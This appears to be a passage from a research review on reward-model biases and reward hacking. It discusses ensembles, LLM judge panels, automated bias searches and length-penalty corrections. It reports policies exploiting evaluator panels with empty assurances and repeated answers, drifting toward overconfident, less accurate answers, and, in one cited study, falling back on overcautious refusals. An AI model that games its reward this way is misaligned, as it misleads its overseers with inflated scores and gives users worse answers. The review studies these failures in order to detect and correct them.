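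The floor is consistent with the proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because it also relies on exactly one claim in each pair being true. The researchers built the pairs to meet this condition, and the guarantee fails if a badly built pair contains two true claims.

The floor doesn't count consistent mistakes. When "smaller" is true, a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both claims but doesn't contradict itself, so without labels its answers look just like correct ones. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10% but the floor is 6%.

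How much the floor captured depended on how the researchers obtained the verdicts:

- The models' own yes-or-no answers contradicted each other often, and the floor captured 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a general tendency to say yes. After the researchers adjusted for it, the range was 30–78%.
- Probes trained on both claims of each pair seldom contradicted themselves, and the floor captured 5–77%. In the worst case, mass-mean probes on reading comprehension, 73% of the false agreements were consistent mistakes by both models.

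A scorer trained to be consistent can therefore have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another scorer. This seriously limits the floor's use for reward models, because a model that compares two contradictory answers ranks one above the other. It never accepts both, so all its mistakes are consistent ones. The floor could apply only to a reward model that accepts or rejects each answer separately, for example by comparing its score with a threshold.

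Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector that uses both models' activations to find false agreements among the claims both models accepted. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 82% when trained on labelled examples from the same dataset and 64% when trained on the other four datasets. With logistic probes, the score fell from 73% to 66%.

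The loss varied by dataset. The mass-mean detector fell only from 87% to 82% on film reviews, but from 80% to 54% on common misconceptions, barely better than guessing. On simple facts, checking the most suspicious tenth of the accepted claims would have caught 78% of the false agreements if the detector was trained on that dataset, but 38% if it was trained on different data. The mass-mean detector did worse than guessing for 67 of the 428 combinations of model pair and new dataset.

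A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ordinary logistic probes trained to recognize true claims in the same dataset did better still, at 90%. Shared errors in these data had no distinctive pattern in the activations, and the best way to find them was to use a more accurate probe for true claims.

A simpler score needs no labels from the new dataset. It ranks an accepted claim as suspicious if at least one of the two probes only just accepted it. It reached 71% with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic probes, better than the detectors trained on other datasets.

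### Where mixing helps

The best evidence for mixing comes from problems with definite answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four language models from different developers solve each problem separately, then selected the candidate answer with the most support among them. Liu compared the correlation between errors in three kinds of panel:

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
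|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Different models, one family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

GPQA contains science questions, and the other four tests contain mathematics problems. Using different models instead of one lowered the correlation on every test. Mixing families is less clearly an improvement, since the single-family panel had the lower correlation on three of the five tests. The mixed-family panel had the lower average correlation because of its results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

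Liu had one model write 12 candidate answers per problem and compared the panel's choice with the answer that model gave most often. The panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 65.4% to 72.6% on a set of 674 olympiad problems. Its 2.6-point gain on GPQA was not statistically significant. When panel size and individual accuracy were held equal, panels of different models beat panels of repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the advantage almost vanished on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

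Liu also compared the panel with four trained scorers of mathematical solutions, including reward models. On MATH-500, the panel chose a correct answer 96.6% of the time and the best of the four scorers did so 95.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On GPQA, which is outside the mathematics they were trained on, the four scored between 26.8% and 32.3%, and the panel scored 35.9%. Because this compares a panel of problem solvers with single reward models, it does not test a mixed ensemble of reward models.

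Much of the panel's advantage depends on the models giving different wrong answers. Suppose five models err independently and each is right 40% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, the right answer wins whenever at least two models give it, which happens 66% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, the right answer needs three votes and wins 32% of the time. The second case applies to reward models choosing between two responses, since all the models that err on a pair choose the same wrong response.

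Liu's results show the same effect. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, but on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten fixed options. On GPQA they did so on six of 198 questions, but two of those were grading mistakes. On another, about how many revolutions a particle makes in an accelerator, all four made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

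### Training against a mixed panel

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tests how reliable a panel of language-model evaluators remains once a policy learns from it, which a fixed set of questions doesn't show. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems. The panel consisted of the policy itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator received the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes", averaged over the panel.

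In this experiment, mentioned earlier, accuracy eventually fell while the panel's reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator, which the policy learned to exploit by repeating the final answer or adding empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy again found templates that earned high reward from the mixed panel.

The averaging rule should have made this difficult, because it averages log-probabilities, and one very low probability sharply reduces the result. If all four evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is −0.11. If one of them gives it 1%, the reward falls to −1.23. The policy's success suggests that few evaluators gave "Yes" a very low probability. But all the evaluators were small by current standards, and one of them was the policy itself, so a panel of stronger models that excluded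 the policy might take longer to exploit.

Liu also used agreement as a training signal, with better results. Liu had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each problem, then trained it on those whose answer matched the consensus of three models from other families. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on solutions that matched the true answers and 1.5 for training on those that matched its own most frequent answer. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, the other models' consensus worked no better than the model's own most frequent answer (gains of 8.5 and 9.0 points). Liu ran each version only once.

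The two training experiments differ in whether the panel saw the policy's solution. In Liu's, the other models settled on an answer without seeing it, so its wording could not influence them. In the other experiment, the evaluators read the solution, as a reward model does, so the policy could learn what persuaded them. Liu's training was also much milder, because it selected solutions only once and did not keep optimizing against the panel.

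Including a few known answers did more to prevent the collapse than adding three model families. With a single evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The researchers suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

The form of the reward may also explain why so few checked problems were enough. The training algorithm compares solutions to the same problem. Once the evaluator gives high scores to solutions that contain empty assurances, all solutions to an ordinary problem score nearly the same, and the policy learns little from them. When the evaluator has the correct answer, a wrong solution scores far below a right one, so the rare checked problems can strongly influence what the policy learns.

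## Finding a bias by changing one feature at a time

An answer key can show whether a mathematical solution is right, but no answer key exists for how long or how flattering a reply should be. For features like these, researchers use controlled pairs, which are two versions of one response that have the same content but differ in a single feature. If that feature should not matter, any difference between the two scores is an error.

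He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give a small example. A user explains that a model's accuracy should be around 70% after an update, and asks what performance to expect. The first version of the reply gives that figure. The second adds a sentence beginning "In other words" that only repeats it. Suppose five reward models score the two versions as follows:

| Version | Scores from five models | Mean | Disagreement |
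|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Padded | 1.5, 1.7, 1.3, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

The models' scores vary no more for the padded reply than for the short one, so a penalty for disagreement would not reduce the padded reply's lead of 0.5. Comparing the two replies reveals the error because every model gives the padded one an extra half point for words that add nothing.

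For an original response $y$ and an altered version $y'$, the difference between model $j$'s scores is

$$r_j(y') - r_j(y) = \big[q(y') - q(y)\big] + \big[e_j(y') - e_j(y)\big]$$

where $q$ is the target quality and $e_j$ the model's error. The model's offset for the prompt cancels. If the two versions are equally good, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference is error, including any part that all the models share. The scores alone could never establish this, because they are compatible with any shared error. The experimenter has to bring in the judgment that the padding is worthless, and that judgment does the work of an anchor.

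Fein and colleagues relied on such judgments when they measured the effects of length, hedging and a user's wrong suggestion. When the value of a feature is less obvious, other people can supply the judgment. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people compare the two versions in each of 100 pairs per feature and used the majority's choice as the standard.

### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

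Longer responses can score higher even when a reward model has no bias toward length, so comparing existing responses, though simpler than changing one feature at a time, can mislead. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a complete answer and 1 point to an incomplete one, and ignores length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are complete but only 30% of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.8 and the short ones 1.3. The gap of 0.5 comes entirely from completeness, and padding an incomplete answer would not change its score.

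The comparison can also hide a real bias. Suppose a second reward model adds 0.3 to every long answer, but long answers in the dataset tend to ramble, so only 30% of them are complete, compared with 60% of the short ones. Both groups then have an average reward of 1.6, and the comparison doesn't show the bonus for length. A policy trained on this reward model could still get the bonus by padding its answers.

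More data would not help in either case, because the comparison measures both how the reward model treats length and how length correlates with quality in the dataset. Reward hacking depends on how much a score would change if only the length of a response changed. Statisticians call the average of such changes a treatment effect.

### Rewrites that change more than one thing

Researchers usually have a language model write the altered version, and it seldom changes only what they asked for. In one test case from He and colleagues, the lower-scoring answer to a question was "FM system". An edit meant to add a reference to the source changed this to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose from −1.82 to −0.62, but the edit also corrected the singular to a plural and added a full stop, so the reference may account for only part of the rise.

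Length is especially hard to isolate. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone, and a reader might reasonably prefer it for those details.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that rewriting the response twice is a partial remedy. They have a language model change the feature and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. If the language model tidies whatever it rewrites, both versions are equally tidy.

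They tested this on film reviews, using a feature that should have no effect on the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, the language model they used, corrected these errors even though it had instructions to change nothing but the opening. One review went through these steps:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
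|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, as Reber and colleagues added more errors, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages moved further from it.

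The method rests on two assumptions. Let $W$ be the feature of interest, equal to 1 or 0, and $\xi$ everything else that a rewrite may alter, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the score is a sum, $g(W) + b(\xi)$, so that spelling matters equally with and without the feature. For an original that has the feature, the two estimates of its effect are then

$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad g(1) - g(0) + b(\xi_0) - b(\xi_1)$$

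$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad g(1) - g(0) + b(\xi_2) - b(\xi_1)$$

where $\xi_0$, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ belong to the original, the first rewrite and the second. The second assumption is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. In that case $b(\xi_1)$ and $b(\xi_2)$ have the same average and cancel over many responses, though not necessarily in any single pair.

The second assumption is doubtful for length. A language model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. If the longer rewrite contains facts worth 0.4 points that the shorter one lacks, the double rewrite includes the full 0.4 in the estimated effect of length. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and that someone has to read samples and judge.

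On several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, the plain comparison gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. The effect of adding is usually the relevant one for predicting reward hacking, because a policy can increase its reward by adding features that the reward model scores highly. The procedure is cheap, at about $60 for rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

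### Searching for biases nobody has named

A controlled pair can test only a feature that somebody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the guessing. They define a bias as a feature that the reward model prefers and a more trusted judge does not. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, from the same series as three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested, and the judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as medical advice, Python debugging and conspiracy theories:

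1. Six language models answer a set of prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. It sees the scores in reverse, so it believes that the reward model's favourites did badly and looks for their faults. This step yields 64 candidate features.
3. A language model adds each candidate feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible.
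4. The reward model scores both versions. The search drops candidates that raise the score least.
5. The judge compares both versions. The search drops candidates that the judge likes most.
6. Of the rest, the search keeps 16 that combine a large gain in score with low approval from the judge. A language model proposes four variations on each, and the new candidates go back to step 3.

After five rounds and a final check on new prompts, 17 candidates remained, from seven of the 20 topics. For this check, three language models from different companies each produced their own rewrites, and a bias counted as real only if it appeared in the rewrites from at least two of them. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

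The reward model favours answers with three spaces between words, a bias that people would be unlikely to guess in advance. It also favours invented content. When rewrites added made-up details but kept the length, style and any refusal unchanged, the score rose by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the rewrite in only 15.6% of cases. A related bias is towards unsupported quotations. In one example, the question was whether a video game had quietly gained a new feature. The original answer included a caveat that the assistant could not verify this, and the rewrite put the caveat in quotation marks and attributed it to the game's developer.

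Each pair in this search consists of an original answer without the feature and a version rewritten once to add it, so the problem Reber and colleagues identified remains. Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of any one, but it doesn't help if all three tidy the text in the same way. This hardly matters for triple spacing, which leaves the words unchanged, but it matters more for a candidate such as adding technical vocabulary. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the rewrites, and most received 9 or 10 out of 10, but the rater was also one of the three rewriters.

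### How much the search misses

To estimate how many biases exist beyond the ten listed, Wang and colleagues planted some of their own. They chose three features that a program can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They used the same reward model as both the model under test and the judge. In the first role, they added a bonus to its scores for answers with the planted feature, and in the second, they subtracted the same amount. They also added random noise to the scores to stand in for everything else that affects them.

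The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. If the scores carry almost no information about the feature, the language model must be proposing it for another reason, probably because fillers and lists are obvious things to suspect. Wang and colleagues conclude that it also proposes features that do not separate high scores from low ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that the language model would find biases as odd as triple spacing.

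The language model's success depended heavily on how often the feature occurred. It found the feature most reliably when a fair share of the answers had it and a fair share did not. If none of the sampled answers has the feature, the first round has no examples of it to use. The test covered only the step that proposes candidates. Each condition had only ten trials, so the recall figures are rough.

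Refinement can find features that are absent from the sampled answers. None of those answers had triple spaces, but the search found that feature by varying earlier candidates. To measure the value of refinement, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates. One ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, another ran for three rounds with eight variations per survivor, and the third generated all 320 candidates at once. The five-round search did best and the one-shot search worst on the strength of the biases they found, with or without a discount for near-duplicates. The researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed the final check, so the ranking could change with more runs.

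Some biases the search finds may never matter. A policy that starts from ordinary text is unlikely to produce triple spaces, for example, and a KL penalty makes it even less likely. Wang and colleagues argue that such biases are still worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones will appear during optimization. Their results are limited to synthetic prompts and one family of reward models.

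### When the judge has the same taste

Like an ensemble, this search relies on disagreement, but between the reward model and a judge rather than among reward models. It can therefore find an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares, provided the judge doesn't share it too. If the judge does, the search treats the preference as deserved and discards it.

Flattery is a likely example. The commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges preferred flattering replies far more often than people did. If a reward model added a full point for flattery and the judge preferred the flattering version 80% of the time, the search would drop flattery at step 5, however large the bonus. When an audit reports no sycophancy, the reward model may have none, or it and the judge may both have it.

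Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not approve of every kind of flattery. One of the 17 candidates was telling the user that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism. The model is newer than the judges in the other study, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may be less prone to the bias, but the search alone cannot establish this.

A judge with an unusual dislike causes the opposite mistake. Another of the 17 candidates was advice to see a mental health professional if a topic causes distress. In the examples, users had asked for confirmation of a conspiracy theory. Some people would find the advice condescending and others kind, so it is unclear whether the reward model or the judge is closer to the target.

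One response is to audit the judge as well. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar iterative search for biases in AI judges. The method alters the responses in a test set using biases already on its list, then prompts the judge to explain its choices in the cases it now gets wrong. A second language model uses the explanations to identify new biases for the list. This model can also miss biases, so people would still need to check a sample of the pairs.

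### Learning to explain a reward model's choices

Wang and colleagues need many rewrites for every new candidate, whereas He and colleagues use rewrites to train an explainer, a language model that reads two responses and names the features that made a particular reward model prefer one of them. To check an explanation, they add the named features to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove them from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in the explainer's training.

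On 300 new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The figure was 35–38% for GPT-4o without such training. The tests measure only whether the score moved in the right direction, not by how much. An edit with a random effect would pass each test half the time and, if the two results were independent, both tests a quarter of the time. The explanations are therefore better than chance, but more than half fail at least one test.

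To find biases, He and colleagues keep an explanation only if it passes both tests and the reward model's choice contradicts the human label for that pair. Using fifty pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six suspected biases, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's own details back to them, and adding an invented confidence range such as "80–90%". A tiny edit can introduce some of these features. For example, replacing "can expect" with "should expect" makes the reply about accuracy more assertive.

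The human label is a better safeguard than an AI judge when AI models share a preference that people lack. It fails when the people who labelled the pairs have the same preference, because the reward model then matches the label and the explanation never qualifies. The label also applies to the whole pair, so it can't show which feature made the preference wrong. A reward model might wrongly prefer a padded answer because it missed a factual mistake, and the padding could still pass both tests. An AI judge is also still used in the last step, when GPT-5.5 selects which of the remaining features to report. Fifty pairs is also a small sample. If the reward model agreed with people on three quarters of them, only about 12 pairs could reveal a bias.

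### Shortcuts written as code

Descriptions such as "formal wording" can be interpreted in different ways. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each suspected shortcut as a line of code that tests whether something is true of a text, such as whether it contains more than a certain number of list items. A program can then check the rule on thousands of examples. The method keeps a rule if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation.

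A rule can pass this check even if a trained model doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for use separately by removing the pattern from a text, keeping the meaning, and checking whether the model's prediction changed. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI's sentence pairs. Of ten rules that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One rule multiplied the odds of a label by ten, yet neither model used it. So even a strong pattern in shared training data does not always become a shared error.

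On preference data, they ran only the first half of the procedure, searching RewardBench 2 for rules that predict the preferred response without testing any reward model. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. Length predicted it in a set of questions with several equally valid answers, and formatting predicted it in other parts of the benchmark. In the questions that require following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules survived.

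These results are correlations, so they may reflect quality rather than a bias. For example, a link between refusals and preference may exist because refusing a dangerous request is often the right response. The results show where a reward model could learn a shortcut, but a controlled test on an actual reward model is needed to show whether it does. Rules written as code cannot capture tone or flattery unless these depend on particular words, so the method is best suited to length and format.

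### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The comparison of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models described earlier scored every token (a word or a piece of one) as a complete answer. This method needs neither rewritten answers nor a list of suspected biases, and it covers every possible one-token answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with ten reward models, whose vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

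Deciding which scores are wrong still requires outside judgment. Christian and colleagues found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones, which has no obvious justification. When they asked for the best thing ever, this held for all ten models. But positive words are more common in English, and after they controlled for each word's emotional tone, the link remained clear in only two of the ten. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight. This finding is again a correlation, and a controlled pair could not replace it because nobody can make a word more common while leaving everything else about it unchanged.

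For a broader comparison with human preferences, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data contained 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 visitors, covering some 7,500 people, objects and ideas. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, two reward models agreed at 0.55 on average, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed at only 0.29. The models thus have a good deal in common that the human ranking lacks, as would be expected if they shared an error.

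In one especially troubling difference, people ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked the same item about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content caused this, because the names of minority groups often appear in the responses that raters reject. The experimenter's judgment is easy to defend here, since the name of a group should not lower an answer's score.

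But the visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the gap may not come from errors in the reward models. One-word answers also leave out most of what a reward model normally scores. Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers by swapping one token at a time, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings with emojis, which a policy trained with a KL penalty would be unlikely to produce.

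## Whether correcting one bias removes the error

Once a controlled comparison has revealed a bias, a developer can try to remove it from the reward. Changing the score is fairly easy, but predicting how the policy will respond is harder, because a policy that no longer gets reward for writing at length may learn another way to get it.

### Four ways to take out a known bias

The simplest correction for length bias is a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token. If the developer sets the penalty too low, padding still raises the score, and if they set it too high, the policy leaves out things the user needs.

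Post-hoc calibration uses data to estimate how much to correct a reward model's scores for length. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve to the scores of many responses as a function of their length, then use each response's height above or below the curve as its corrected score. The curve can bend, so it can follow a reward model that favours length only up to a point. But the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, and it compares responses to different prompts, which best-of-n and reinforcement learning never do. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

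That second feature can create a bias where there was none. Suppose a reward model ignores length. It gives 1 point to each of two answers to an easy question, which have 100 and 200 words, and 4 points to each of two answers to a hard question, which have 400 and 500 words. The 3-point difference between the questions does not affect selection, yet a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.9 points per 100 words. After the developer subtracts this line, length and score are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.9 points higher than the longer one.

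Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations. Just before the final layer, the network represents each response as a list of numbers $h$. They average $h$ over long correct solutions and over short correct solutions to the same problems, and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as the direction $p$ that represents length. Then they remove that direction from every response:

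$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $p$. If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the correction changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. Since $w^\top p$ is positive in a reward model that rewards length and negative in one that penalizes it, the same procedure works against either bias. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa and raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized long solutions.

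This treatment reduced length bias and the penalty for hedging, and in three of the five models it also reduced bias from answer position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a percentage point. The treatment did not work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or doing other damage. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant, because it is entangled with the content of the response.

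Even where a direction exists, removing it completely can make results worse. In the test that added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, full removal raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. Skywork-Llama-8B's response to stated confidence evidently contained useful information that full removal discarded.

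The fourth approach changes the training. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also registers curved relationships, such as a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones. If $c$ is the reward model's choice between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $b$ records which of them is longer, the training objective is

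$$\max\; I(c;\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(c;\, b)$$

Neither term is easy to compute, so the usual Bradley-Terry loss serves as a proxy for the first. For the second, a small classifier learns to predict from the network's activations which response is longer, and the reward model learns to make those predictions uninformative while still predicting the preferences.

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the correlation between length and score fell modestly, from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect response quality. Policies trained on the corrected reward averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline, but about three quarters of that gain came from the trivia test TriviaQA.

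The method had a larger effect on biases that Li and colleagues planted by adding pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one only by bold type or a list. These pairs made up about 2% of the training data, yet an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text in 89% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. The correction reduced these figures to 51% and 52%. If the goal is to match what users want, removing the preference for lists may make the reward model less accurate, because people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked lists about as much as reward models did.

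To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some responses, mostly preferred ones. When they later put the phrase in front of worse responses, the corrected model still ranked 88.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for the ordinary model. A bias toward a fixed phrase is much easier to remove than a general bias toward agreement, which resisted correction in Fein and colleagues' work.

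### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

All these corrections can pass a test of the bias they target. Lamparth and colleagues examined what else changes when a policy trains on the corrected reward. They call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias moves the policy towards another without improving its answers.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score, and ran each version with four random seeds. They then had each policy answer questions from TriviaQA and state the probability that each answer was right.

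| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

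The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. Under the larger penalty, the policy also became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. None of these changes occurred in training without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy, measured by challenging the policy's answers, did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's lower scores for hedged answers. Hedging also adds words, so under the larger penalty a 12-token hedge lowers the score by almost a full point, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for it. Both deductions push the policy to drop the hedge.

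The explanation is plausible, but the fall in accuracy is better established than the move towards confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident. Results varied a good deal across the four seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the final TriviaQA accuracy. The smaller penalty had no clear effect on accuracy or confidence. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and it capped answers at 256 tokens, so the penalty applied to answers that were already fairly short.

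A penalty may also lead a policy to a different form of reward hacking. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other language models with a similar length penalty and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples and did not measure whether the penalty had increased these refusals.

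### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues sort such results by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether target quality changed and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changed. A spurious feature is one that makes no difference to quality once the other features are known.

| | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
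|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Contaminated success |
| **Quality stays the same** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the run with the larger penalty as harmful substitution, because accuracy fell and confidence rose.

A developer can distinguish between two causes of overcorrection by applying only part of the correction. If subtracting half the estimated length bonus gives a better policy than subtracting none, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is removing something that contributes to quality, such as the detail that makes an answer complete.

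The outcome may also depend on which responses the developer used to estimate the correction. A length correction fitted to AI judges' preferences could succeed where one fitted to human preferences fails, or the reverse. Lamparth and colleagues classify this sensitivity separately.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can in general distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response in it is known.

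The proof describes each response by three numerical features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. In the audit set, the features are independent and normally distributed. In the policy's responses before training, they are also normally distributed but may be correlated, with correlations given by a matrix $\Sigma$.

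For a reward $a^\top y$ that weights the three numbers by $a$, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting distribution by $e^{a^\top y/\beta}$. Multiplying a normal distribution by such a factor shifts its mean and leaves its shape alone:

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2} y^\top \Sigma^{-1} y}\; e^{a^\top y/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-m)}, \qquad m = \Sigma a/\beta$$

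Taking length out of the reward changes its weight in $a$ from 1 to 0. The average of every other feature therefore falls by that feature's correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. If longer responses tend to be better, quality falls, and if they tend to be worse, it rises. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
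|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, the two rewards and the true quality are the same in all four cases, so every statistic calculated from them is the same too. The cases differ in how features occur together in the policy's own writing, and the audit set contains no information about that.

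The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so the second feature falls after the correction. The definitions count any change as redirection, whether the feature rises or falls. A length correction that also reduced flattery would therefore count as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it.

Li and colleagues' results fit the theorem's claim that the starting policy matters. As a baseline, they subtracted a thousandth of a point per token during reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on the nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4%. With a different starting model, it rose from 55.7% to 56.5%. Differences this small could be chance, but results on individual benchmarks also varied. With Llama, accuracy fell by 8 points on GSM8K and rose by almost 15 on TriviaQA, whereas the harsher penalty in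 the other experiment lowered TriviaQA accuracy.

A correction can also change the scale of the scores, which ranking tests don't detect because the order of the answers, and so the reward model's accuracy, stays the same. Doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. In the first section's example with three answers, that alone made the worst answer the most likely one.

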